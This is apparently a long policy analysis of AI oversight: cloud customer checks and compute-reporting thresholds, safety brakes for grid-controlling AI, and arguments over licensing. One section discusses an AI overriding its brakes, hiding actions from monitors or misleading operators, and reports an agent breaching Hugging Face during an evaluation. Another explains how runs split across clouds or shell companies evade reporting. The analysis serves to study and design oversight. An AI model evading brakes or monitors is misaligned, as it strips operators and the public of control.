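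A provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so it does not know what a model was trained on, which safety tests the developer ran or how the model did in them. It can close an account, but it cannot identify and stop one dangerous model without inspecting what the customer is running. This limits what customer checks can do for Smith's licensing plan. A cloud company could confirm that Alder, the imaginary developer in the earlier example, has a license and is using about as much computing as it declared, but not that its risk assessment is honest.

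Heim and colleagues considered it unacceptable for providers to demand to read all of their customers' code and data, and customers would too. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", in which the chip hides code and data even from the data center's owner. The same technology might eventually help regulators, because a chip could produce proof, without revealing the model, that a developer had run a certain test. In 2024, nobody had fully validated this for commercial use.

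Foreign customers have an additional reason to worry about what an American provider knows about them. In 2022, the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. These customers may see little difference between a cloud company keeping records for safety and keeping them for the US government.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose Alder now plans a larger model, which will take 10²⁶ FLOP to train. President Biden used this figure in a 2023 executive order as the point at which developers had to report a training run. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

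10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

With 30,000 chips, that takes about 96 days. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, nearly twice as many chip-days. A provider that knows only the rental hours should treat the result as rough.

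If Alder rents all 30,000 chips from one cloud company, Birch, the scheme works well because Birch sees the order before training starts. Even if Birch missed the order, its running total would reach 50 percent of the threshold around day 48 and 80 percent around day 77.

Now suppose that Alder rents 10,000 chips from each of three companies and trains on all of them at once. Each company supplies about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the 96 days, a third of the threshold. None of them reaches the 50 percent warning, so all three could follow the rules perfectly without noticing that the combined run reaches the threshold.

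A common regulator could add the figures together, but only if the providers report customers well before they reach the threshold. Suppose they must report every customer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder's 10,000 chips at each company perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so each company would file a report on about day 29. From the three reports naming Alder, the regulator could calculate that Alder was on course to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would have about 67 days to ask why before that happened.

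The reports would not prove that Alder was training one large model, because it might be training a dozen smaller ones or serving users. Even a developer with a single project does many trial runs, and Egan and Heim noted that its total compute use can be two to four times that of the final training run. A customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the final run. The regulator would have to ask Alder for an explanation and compare it with what the three providers could see.

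Splitting the run is also technically difficult. Chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly, so developers prefer a single cluster. Heavy traffic between rival clouds would also look odd. Alder could avoid that traffic by using 30,000 chips at one company for 32 days and then moving the unfinished model to the next. Each provider would again see only a third of the total computation, but would see all 30,000 chips running at once. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted providers to measure how fast a customer computes as well as how much.

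The three companies could also share information about their customers directly. American antitrust law may restrict this because they are competitors, although Egan and Heim pointed out that the authorities had accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. Cryptographic methods can also let two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. Reporting to a regulator is simpler and does not require the companies to reveal their best customers to each other.

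### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The regulator can add up these reports correctly only if it knows which ones concern the same customer. If Alder rents through three shell companies, the regulator receives three reports about customers that appear unrelated. Banks have the same problem, and FinCEN has struggled with it for years. Heim and colleagues suggested copying the banks' most intensive checks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. Such checks are realistic for the few dozen customers who might train a frontier model, but some would still get through, because a government that wants a model badly enough can afford a convincing front company.

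Resellers are a greater difficulty, because the provider may check its own customer properly and still not know who is using the service. An API reseller, for example, opens an account with a model company and sells the use of it to other people. An API is the channel through which other programs send requests to a model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defense agency, warned of a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across many sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers were using software originally built for testing an organization's defenses. The NCSC said the attackers' costs had fallen largely because this software was widely available, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’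 in AI-driven attacks*).

The warning concerns finished models, not rented chips, so it counts more against the broad customer checks Smith described than against Egan and Heim's scheme. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability from the tools. Still, people had found ways to get access without going through the model companies, and stricter identity checks by those companies would make resold access more valuable. Egan and Heim proposed investigating anyone who sublets computing, and the US government's proposed rule of 2024 would have required foreign resellers to check their own customers. Both measures can work for resellers with a business to lose, but illegal resellers will not check their customers.

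Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a thief who logs in to a verified customer's account looks like that customer, however carefully the provider checked the original documents. The provider is most likely to notice the thief through a change in behavior, such as logins from a new country or a sudden jump in use.

Anthropic's experience supports monitoring how customers behave, though it is not evidence for verifying their identities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarized Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked the model for, not by which Anthropic product they used. It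 expected this signal to weaken as attackers build more software around the model to automate attacks. The study does not show how many malicious users Anthropic missed.

It also makes Smith's unanswered question about responsibility more pressing. The company that runs a model can examine what users ask it, while a company that only rents out chips sees how long they are used, how much power they draw and how much traffic they handle. If one company holds the identity documents and another sees the suspicious requests, neither can connect a person with a pattern of behavior, as a bank does. Microsoft can make that connection when it runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sells access to them. It is much less able to do so when a developer rents its chips and serves users independently.

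Some developers own their data centers and need no cloud company, so an identity check is pointless when, for example, Google's AI researchers use Google's chips. Egan and Heim wanted companies to monitor and record such internal use too, but thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require it. Because these companies would be reporting on themselves, Heim and colleagues proposed spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, and a registry of chip sales. Officials could use the registry to compare the number of chips a company had bought with the number it declared. This would help them find hidden clusters, but would not show what the declared chips were used for.

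Customer checks do least to control models whose weights are public. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that such models were approaching the hacking abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An American provider could have checked the developer of such a model only if the developer had rented the provider's chips to train it. An attacker who rents a server to run the finished model would stay far below Egan and Heim's threshold, and one who runs it on a home computer has no provider to check them.

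## Safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure

Customer checks deal with people who misuse AI, but AI can also go wrong while an honest customer, such as a power company, is using it to run something the public depends on. Smith proposed safety brakes for these cases.

Smith explained the idea with the history of elevators. People in the 1850s thought elevators were too dangerous, until Elisha Otis cut his elevator's cable in front of a crowd at the 1854 World's Fair in New York and its brake caught the falling car. Smith credited that brake with making the modern city possible and drew the same lesson from circuit breakers and the emergency brakes on school buses. In his account, brakes make the public willing to use a new machine, so companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to support them.

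The comparison to elevator brakes has a weakness, because an elevator stopped between floors is safe, but a power grid or water system can become dangerous when its controls stop. Another of Smith's examples, the collision-avoidance system in an airplane, fits better because the pilot has to keep flying after the warning.

### Four steps and four criteria

Smith asked governments to take four steps:

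1. The government defines which AI systems need brakes. In the United States, the Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 16 sectors, including energy and communications. Smith wanted to cover only AI that controls the infrastructure, so a chatbot that answers a water company's customers would need no brake.
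2. Developers build the brakes in. The system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it behaves in ways nobody intended.
3. Operators test and monitor the system in the setting where they will use it, because a test of the underlying model does not show how it will behave in a particular control room. Smith wanted it to be "provable" that people stay in control at all times.
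4. The system runs only in a licensed data center, whose operator can step in separately if the first brake fails.

For the first step, he suggested starting with AI systems that:

- make decisions or take actions that affect a large network;
- handle physical inputs and outputs;
- work on their own, or partly on their own; and
- could cause large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Because of the "and", a system has to meet all four criteria. AI that routes payments between banks could do enormous economic damage, but it would probably not be covered because it moves nothing physical. The third criterion is loose. If an AI system recommends changes to a water network and an employee approves each one with a click, several hundred times a shift, the water company could say that a person makes every decision, although nobody can think properly about that many.

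Smith also said he was most concerned about highly capable systems, yet none of the four criteria measures capability. Small models can control equipment too. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by American, Australian and other allied security agencies, including CISA, ASD's ACSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment. Some modern controllers already run lightweight models for tasks such as balancing loads, according to the guidance. Such a model runs in a box beside the equipment, so requiring it to run in a licensed data center makes little sense.

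In September 2023, Smith conceded that few AI systems yet had the kind of control that would require a brake. Two years later, the agencies still gave mostly modest examples, such as predictive models that spot faults or forecast maintenance needs. They placed language models mainly in office work and advised that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for physical equipment.

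### Balancing a power grid

Smith gave no worked example of a brake, so this one is imaginary. A grid operator, Cedar, serves a region that is using 20,000 megawatts of power on a hot evening. Supply has to match demand from one second to the next. Cedar uses an AI system that Alder developed and that runs in Birch's data center. Alder and Birch are the imaginary companies from the earlier examples. Every four seconds the system sends orders to power stations and large batteries without waiting for a person to approve them, so it meets all four criteria. The batteries are supplying 1,000 megawatts on its orders. Then a sensor fails, and the bad reading leads the AI to push too much power through one transmission line.

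Cedar should have a separate, much simpler program check the AI's orders rather than rely on the AI to detect its own mistakes. The program compares every order with fixed limits set by Cedar's engineers, such as the most power each line may carry, and takes readings from different sensors than the AI uses. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend fixed thresholds and alternative sensors. When an order would overload a line, the program blocks it and triggers the safety brake.

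The program acts first because people are too slow. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before the operators notice it. Cedar's staff can also pull the brake themselves, for instance when the orders stay within every limit but make no sense. If all of this fails, Birch can cut the AI off from the data center. Smith did not say who would tell Birch to do that. Birch cannot see whether the grid is in trouble, so it would need a call from Cedar or a regulator, or an automatic signal from Cedar's equipment.

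Something else then has to run the grid, and the agencies want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. For Cedar, that means an older program that adjusts the power stations by a fixed formula, with the control-room staff as backup. Cedar has to maintain the program and train staff in manual control, though it seldom needs either. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, and preventing this would use up some of the money that Cedar hoped to save with the AI.

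Now suppose that Birch simply switches the AI off, and that Cedar's batteries stop supplying power when the orders stop. The grid loses 1,000 megawatts at once. American grids run at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. In the first moments it drops at roughly this rate:

rate of fall = (power lost × 60) ÷ (2 × H × total power)

H is the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators divided by their total power, which gives a number of seconds. If H is 4 seconds and the generators' total power is 20,000 megawatts, the result is:

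(1,000 × 60) ÷ (2 × 4 × 20,000) = 0.375 hertz per second

If protective equipment starts to disconnect customers at 59.5 hertz, the grid reaches that point in about 1.3 seconds, too soon for any person to act. Other generators would respond automatically and slow the fall in frequency, perhaps enough to avoid disconnections. If not, pulling the brake could cause the blackout Birch was trying to prevent.

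Cedar can avoid this by having the batteries return to the last order that passed the check, since the most recent order may be the faulty one. The older program then takes over, and Cedar withdraws the batteries at 100 megawatts a minute over ten minutes as power stations replace them. A safety brake for a grid is therefore mostly a planned handover to another program and other sources of power. The agencies ask for AI that can "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. Smith asked for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, but he did not describe what should replace it.

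False alarms are another problem. One order every four seconds is 21,600 a day. If the checking program wrongly blocks one order in 10,000, it will trigger the brake about twice a day, and Cedar's staff will soon want to loosen the limits.

The second brake, in the data center, also has a drawback. The agencies caution that a cloud connection can add delay and give attackers a way in. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outsiders permanent access to it, and they tell operators to ask whether a supplier's AI can run on site. Cedar's AI has to send orders into that network, so Birch's brake requires a connection that an attacker could use. If Cedar built its own licensed data center, it would be responsible for both brakes, and the second would be less independent of the first.

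### Could the AI work around its brakes?

Smith himself raised the objection that if AI becomes more capable than people, it might override its brakes, or predict how the staff will respond at each step and plan around those responses. He answered that in the Alignment Research Center's tests, neither GPT-4 nor Claude had proved capable of escaping human control. He added that developers had to keep testing, and used the point to introduce his case for regulating frontier models.

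The reply was reasonable in May 2023, but it answered an objection about future models by describing two existing ones. Results of this kind stop holding as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

An incident in July 2026 also shows why people who want to be able to stop an AI system first have to keep it where they can reach it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal evaluation. The evaluation prompted the models to carry out advanced attacks, so the breach is not evidence that they resist control for reasons of their own. It does show that a test inside one company can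 lead to a breach at another.

The case for safety brakes now has to rest on the design of the brake rather than the weakness of the models. Cedar's checking program works without the AI's cooperation and without anyone having to guess what the AI intends. If the program runs on separate equipment and the AI cannot change the limits, it would still block dangerous orders from a much more capable AI. That makes it a better defense than a monitor that looks for signs of bad behavior, which a capable system might learn to hide.

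Even a well-built brake can miss harm that breaks no limit. For example, the AI could drain the batteries all afternoon so that they are empty at the evening peak. It could also mislead the staff, who rely partly on its forecasts to monitor the grid. The second half of Smith's objection, about predicting people, is harder to answer than the first, because engineers can isolate a circuit breaker from the AI but not the staff who work with it every day.

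Birch's brake helps most when the software itself is the problem, since a data center operator can disconnect the machines whatever the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is good evidence that a company can build a central stop for its own models. On Cedar's grid, though, the AI could send eight or nine more orders in 35 seconds, and that time is counted only from when somebody gives the halt order. OpenAI also has an easier task than Cedar, because stopping a research job doesn't cut off anyone's power.

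### What governments did with the idea

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure, which it developed with industry leaders (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *Setting the Standard*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the department's recommendations to infrastructure owners and operators, including that they "implement safety mechanisms" and establish appropriate human oversight. An operator could follow that advice with a brake as thorough as Cedar's or with a much weaker one. The allied agencies' guidance of December 2025 is far more exact about thresholds and fallbacks, but it is also voluntary.

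Montana came close to requiring a brake. Its Right to Compute Act mainly protects people's right to own and use computers from state and local restrictions. But the first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced on 24 January 2025, also required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the operator had to consider what the shutdown might disrupt. The operator also had to prepare a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year. The bill therefore covered the handover from AI to human control, which Smith had left out.

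Legislators removed the whole duty before the governor signed the bill on 16 April (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). Instead of a brake, the Montana law requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework. The operator may write the policy "after deploying the system", and the act sets no deadline for it and no penalty for failing to write one. The act applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". It doesn't define that term, so it is hard to tell whether Cedar's system would count.

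The change may make a brake harder to require later. Under the act, Montana's state and local governments may restrict the lawful use of computers only where this is demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest. The first version listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest. The Montana Legislature replaced it in the amended text with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue for brakes, but it could no longer point out that the act itself names shutdown as a compelling interest.

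Some descriptions of Montana's law still match the first draft. The Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* says the law requires a shutdown mechanism. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly explains that the amendment removed that requirement. The mistake could mislead legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina, which were considering similar bills in 2026. ALEC, an organization that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, also has a model bill for other states, the *Right to Compute Act*. Its list of compelling interests includes the risk management policy, as does the list in Montana's final law.

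The European Union's AI Act does require a brake. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses Cedar's problem, at least in principle, because batteries that all switch off at once do not leave the grid in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether that covers an AI system that balances a grid depends on how regulators interpret "safety component".

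European operators do not have to comply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require brakes on the largest AI systems wherever people use them, not just in infrastructure. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) called it a "braking system" that would let American AI accelerate, much the same argument Smith drew from Otis.

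The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order it to do so. Serious incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor, so the drafters plainly took seriously the objection Smith had raised against himself. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

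The bill would not have covered the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. Alder might fall below either figure, and Cedar, which only uses the AI to run its own grid, would have no duties.

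When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to have companies move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill does not require this for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident. If 30 utilities relied on one company's model, a single order could shut it down for all of them at once, and the bill does not require any of them to have a fallback.

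In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the Congress ended. Neither his bill nor the laws in Montana and Europe would require infrastructure AI to run in a licensed data center.

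## The case against licensing, and rival plans for overseeing the cloud

Nearly everything Smith proposed depended on licensed data centers, and his critics objected to them for different reasons. Some expected licensing to protect Microsoft from competition, and some thought no government could enforce it. Others, worried about monopoly, wanted much tougher rules for cloud companies than Smith did.

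### Who gains from a license

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, responded to the Blueprint within four days. He warned of a "Coming Battle over Computational Control" in the title of his essay. A week later, he and Neil Chilson argued against licensing on economic grounds in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They wrote that all agencies tend to end up serving the companies they regulate. An agency that writes rules for a single industry is most at risk, because it shares the industry's interest in avoiding disruption. Established companies that help write the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs.

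Smith had offered to help governments set the threshold, so the description fits Microsoft fairly well. Its nearly 350 AI governance staff give it less of an advantage than it seems, because most of them did work that no license would require. If a license took a tenth of them, or 35 people, and each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $10.5 million a year. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes licensing, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million to train. On these figures, a company that could afford to train such a model could also afford the licensing staff.

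Waiting for a license would probably hurt a small company more than a large one. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, expects its new model to be the best on the market for twelve months, and the agency takes four months to decide. Alder loses a third of its lead and has to pay its staff in the meantime, while Microsoft can rely on revenue from its other products.

Microsoft would also gain as a cloud provider. "Know your cloud" would require developers of the most capable models to use licensed data centers, and three companies dominate the cloud business. At the end of 2024, Amazon had 31 percent of the world market, Microsoft 24 percent and Google's parent Alphabet 11 percent, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Even if a competitor built the best model, Microsoft could still earn money by renting computing power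 to that company.

Smith expected licensed suppliers to compete, and he would let developers get licenses for their own data centers. His best answer to the capture argument is that the license requirement wouldn't apply to the "rich ecosystem" of ordinary models. In 2023 only a handful of companies were near the threshold for needing a license. But the capture argument is about challengers, and the exemption doesn't help a challenger that is about to cross that threshold.

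New suppliers have appeared since 2023. CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and Oracle and OpenAI are investors in Stargate, a venture that builds data centers for OpenAI. But few are independent of the companies they compete with. Ramzanali notes that CoreWeave's investors include Nvidia and OpenAI, that Microsoft is one of its customers, and that its market value in 2025 was about a fortieth of a hyperscaler's.

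The industry's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate advanced models, counts against the simple version of the capture argument. If such rules protect the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed the bill, which would have required safety plans but no license. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that large parts of the industry fought it hard, and that Anthropic opposed it before giving it hedged support. Chilson and Thierer could answer that companies only like rules they have written themselves, but an argument that explains both support and opposition is hard to test.

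### Falling costs and copied weights

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that a license would work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they pointed out that malicious developers will not apply for one, so the regulator has to watch data centers for unlicensed training runs. As training gets cheaper, it has to watch smaller and smaller customers, and eventually there are too many to police.

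Their evidence came from image recognition, where the cost of training a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of about 1.72 a year. If the cost of a $100 million language model fell at the same rate, then after *t* years it would be:

C(t) = $100 million ÷ 1.72ᵗ

The same abilities would cost about $11 million after four years and $1.3 million after eight. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

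They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, and estimated that a developer could train it for less than $1 million. Training used 384 GPUs for 60 days, or about 553,000 GPU-hours. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore holds only at prices near the bottom of that range, but thousands of companies could afford even the higher figure.

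Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licensing would concentrate the industry. This complaint and the one that nobody can enforce a license could both be right, but about different periods, since an unenforceable license should not keep anyone out of the market. In the first years, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and is hard to hide, so the license binds almost every developer in the country. Later, a determined group can train an equivalent model in secret, while a start-up with investors and a registered address still has to apply.

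The spread of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, has mostly proved them right. In July 2023 Howard judged the best open models to be about as good as the cheaper commercial ones, but not as good as GPT-4. Two years later, according to Ramzanali, all three big clouds offered open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Models better than the GPT-4 of 2023 are now free to download. If Congress had fixed a threshold at that level, developers would now be applying for permission to build models no better than those anyone can download.

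Under Smith's plan, Azure would have had to refuse to run a model like DeepSeek R1 if the model was over the threshold and its developer had no American license. A company with enough chips of its own could still have run a downloaded copy.

Data centers still matter for training. Howard predicted that volunteers might train large models together on their gaming computers, but Ramzanali's three examples all come from companies with large computing resources. An American license could have covered Meta and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek unless it trained on American clouds. The delay from a license would therefore last roughly as long as foreign developers need to catch up, which may be much less time than training takes to become cheap.

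Even a short delay could help if hospitals and software companies used it to fix their weaknesses, but a license would not make them do so.

### The argument over openness

Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which he criticized in his essay. The paper, published that July, is the most detailed academic case for licensing. Its 24 authors came from 22 institutions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Microsoft author was Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, so the paper is not independent support for Smith's plan. Most of the institutions are universities and research centers, although Howard complained that investors in OpenAI and Google also fund some of them.

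Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards for frontier models, and either an authority that could punish companies for breaking them or a licensing system. They were clearer than Smith about when a license should apply. A developer would need one to deploy a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. A second license, for development, might be needed because a model could be stolen before release or kept for the company's own use. To get it, a developer might have to protect the model against theft and assess the risks before training starts.

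Howard replied that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that is useless for blackmail. The government can only limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT, he said, while the company's own staff still have the full model. He argued that the license does little good and some harm to competition if AI stops improving. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the license leaves it with a few companies, and everyone else has a strong motive to steal it, bribe somebody for it or take over the licensing board.

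He preferred to regulate what people do with AI. Whoever causes harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass a safety check first. Smith held a similar view about power grids. Open models would also let far more people look for flaws and build defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan had a related worry about "monoculture". If thousands of products run on one model, they share its security holes, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected everywhere.

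Howard's two cases leave out the one that worries regulators most, a model that is very good at hacking long before it is the most powerful technology in history. A license might then prevent real damage without giving anyone control of society. His faith in open defense also depends on defenders gaining more from a published model than attackers do. The NCSC's warning about attackers with cheap open models is some evidence against him, but it doesn't cover what defenders gained.

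Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does no harm until somebody uses it. Yet the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Howard can count that test as use, and in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) he recognized that a company can deploy a model internally. But a law on use would then have to cover work inside the laboratory, and it would begin to resemble the development license he opposes.

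The later essay makes a better point, that rules on release hardly affect the big companies. Howard distinguished releasing a model, which means publishing it, from deploying it in a product or service, which is what those companies mostly do. Smith's plan covers both release and deployment, but OpenAI could meet the plan's data center rule by choosing the right supplier, while a developer that publishes its weights could not meet it at all.

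In 2023 Howard thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 percent. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide over a cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the restrictions had since eased, and that critics thought the result looked like a licensing regime. Smith thought the government was right to act but said it had "only one regulatory tool". The episode weakens the argument that rejecting licensing keeps developers free, since the government blocked the models anyway, under rules that developers could not read beforehand. It also gives Howard a real example of officials deciding who may use a powerful model.

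Some supporters of licensing had no models or data centers to sell. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth group Encode Justice, supports a tiered federal system like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. That system would address present harms as well as future dangers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published the criticism that licensing is inadequate, especially if it covers only the largest models. Smith cannot easily satisfy both these critics and Chilson and Thierer, because a broader license would address more of the harm but also cover more small companies.

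### What a regulator could judge

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, asked whether licensing would reduce the harm its supporters fear, using biological weapons as an example. In 2023, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to MIT students within an hour and gave advice on how to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar advice on Wikipedia. If an attacker can learn as much from an encyclopedia, they argued, the government might do better to control laboratories and raw materials.

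Their comparison used a chatbot that is several generations old, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But they were right that what matters is how much a model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, and a regulator would have to measure that again for each new generation of models.

An agency also needs criteria for granting and revoking licenses, often before anyone knows what the next model can do. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), examined whether the American drug approval system would suit frontier AI. Under that system, a company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government bases the license on the results. A vaccine has a recipe and a purpose, so a trial can show whether it works. Carpenter and Ezell thought AI fitted poorly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to estimate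 their likelihood reliably.

Defining the product is a practical problem. If Alder gets a license for its model in March and retrains part of it in April, the agency has to decide whether it is still the same model. If every change needs approval, the reviewers will always be behind; Chilson and Thierer noted that developers were updating AI systems weekly or even daily. If no change needs approval, Alder could get a mild version approved and then alter it.

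Chilson and Thierer also doubted that one agency could have the necessary expertise. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with those in music, and existing agencies know their own fields. This is a good argument against a regulator for all uses of AI, but the agency in the Blueprint would have dealt only with models and data centers, and Chilson and Thierer conceded that AI has "a common core of technical knowledge". Their objection became stronger once Smith wanted to license some applications too.

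They also suggested that if code counts as speech, algorithms do too, which would raise a First Amendment issue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out licensing. It finds a separate difficulty in due process, which requires the government to say clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Smith left this open, since his text and his chart disagree about when the license applies. A company refused permission after spending $100 million on training has a much stronger grievance than one refused at the start.

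Several critics offered lighter alternatives:

- Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on the same research as Guha and colleagues' article, favored reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight. The government could then learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring a large new staff.
- Guha and colleagues saw some use in a register of models, which would let officials tell whether two incident reports concern the same system. Developers could also register their tests before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials, so that they could not publish only the flattering results.
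- Google wanted existing agencies to report regularly on gaps in the law. Fortune (2023) thought those reports might eventually lead to a new regulator.
- Thierer favored what lawyers call soft law, such as voluntary codes, insurance and outside accreditation, according to the R Street Institute's *How to avoid federal over-regulation of artificial intelligence*. He and Microsoft both recommended the federal AI Risk Management Framework.

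These measures would cost start-ups less than a license and produce much of the same information. But none would let an official stop a release that looks dangerous, which is the main reason for licensing.

### The cloud as a public utility

Ramzanali begins with the cloud itself, which supports far more than AI. Companies and governments around the world spent $632 billion on it in 2023, and cloud failures have grounded flights and halted government services. The three hyperscalers together hold about as large a share of their market as the three biggest American airlines or broadband providers hold of theirs, and a far larger share than the three biggest banks.

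Ramzanali worries most about conflicts of interest. A hyperscaler can be a developer's supplier, investor, customer and competitor at once. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI in return for 49 percent of its future profits up to a limit. He also cites a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finding that one hyperscaler had moved a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner.

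An example shows how such a conflict works. Suppose that Birch, the imaginary cloud company, is entitled to 49 percent of Alder's profits, and that a rival developer, Dogwood, wants to rent chips. Birch would earn $30 million from the rental, but Dogwood's new model would cost Alder $80 million in profit. Birch's share of that loss is:

0.49 × $80 million = $39.2 million

Birch is therefore $9.2 million better off if Dogwood never trains its model. Refusing the order helps Birch only if Dogwood can't train its model on another cloud. Otherwise, Alder still loses the $80 million and Birch also loses the rent. With fewer licensed clouds, Birch is more likely to profit from refusing. Customer checks could make this worse, because they would give Birch an official reason to ask Dogwood, Alder's rival, what it is building and who is funding it.

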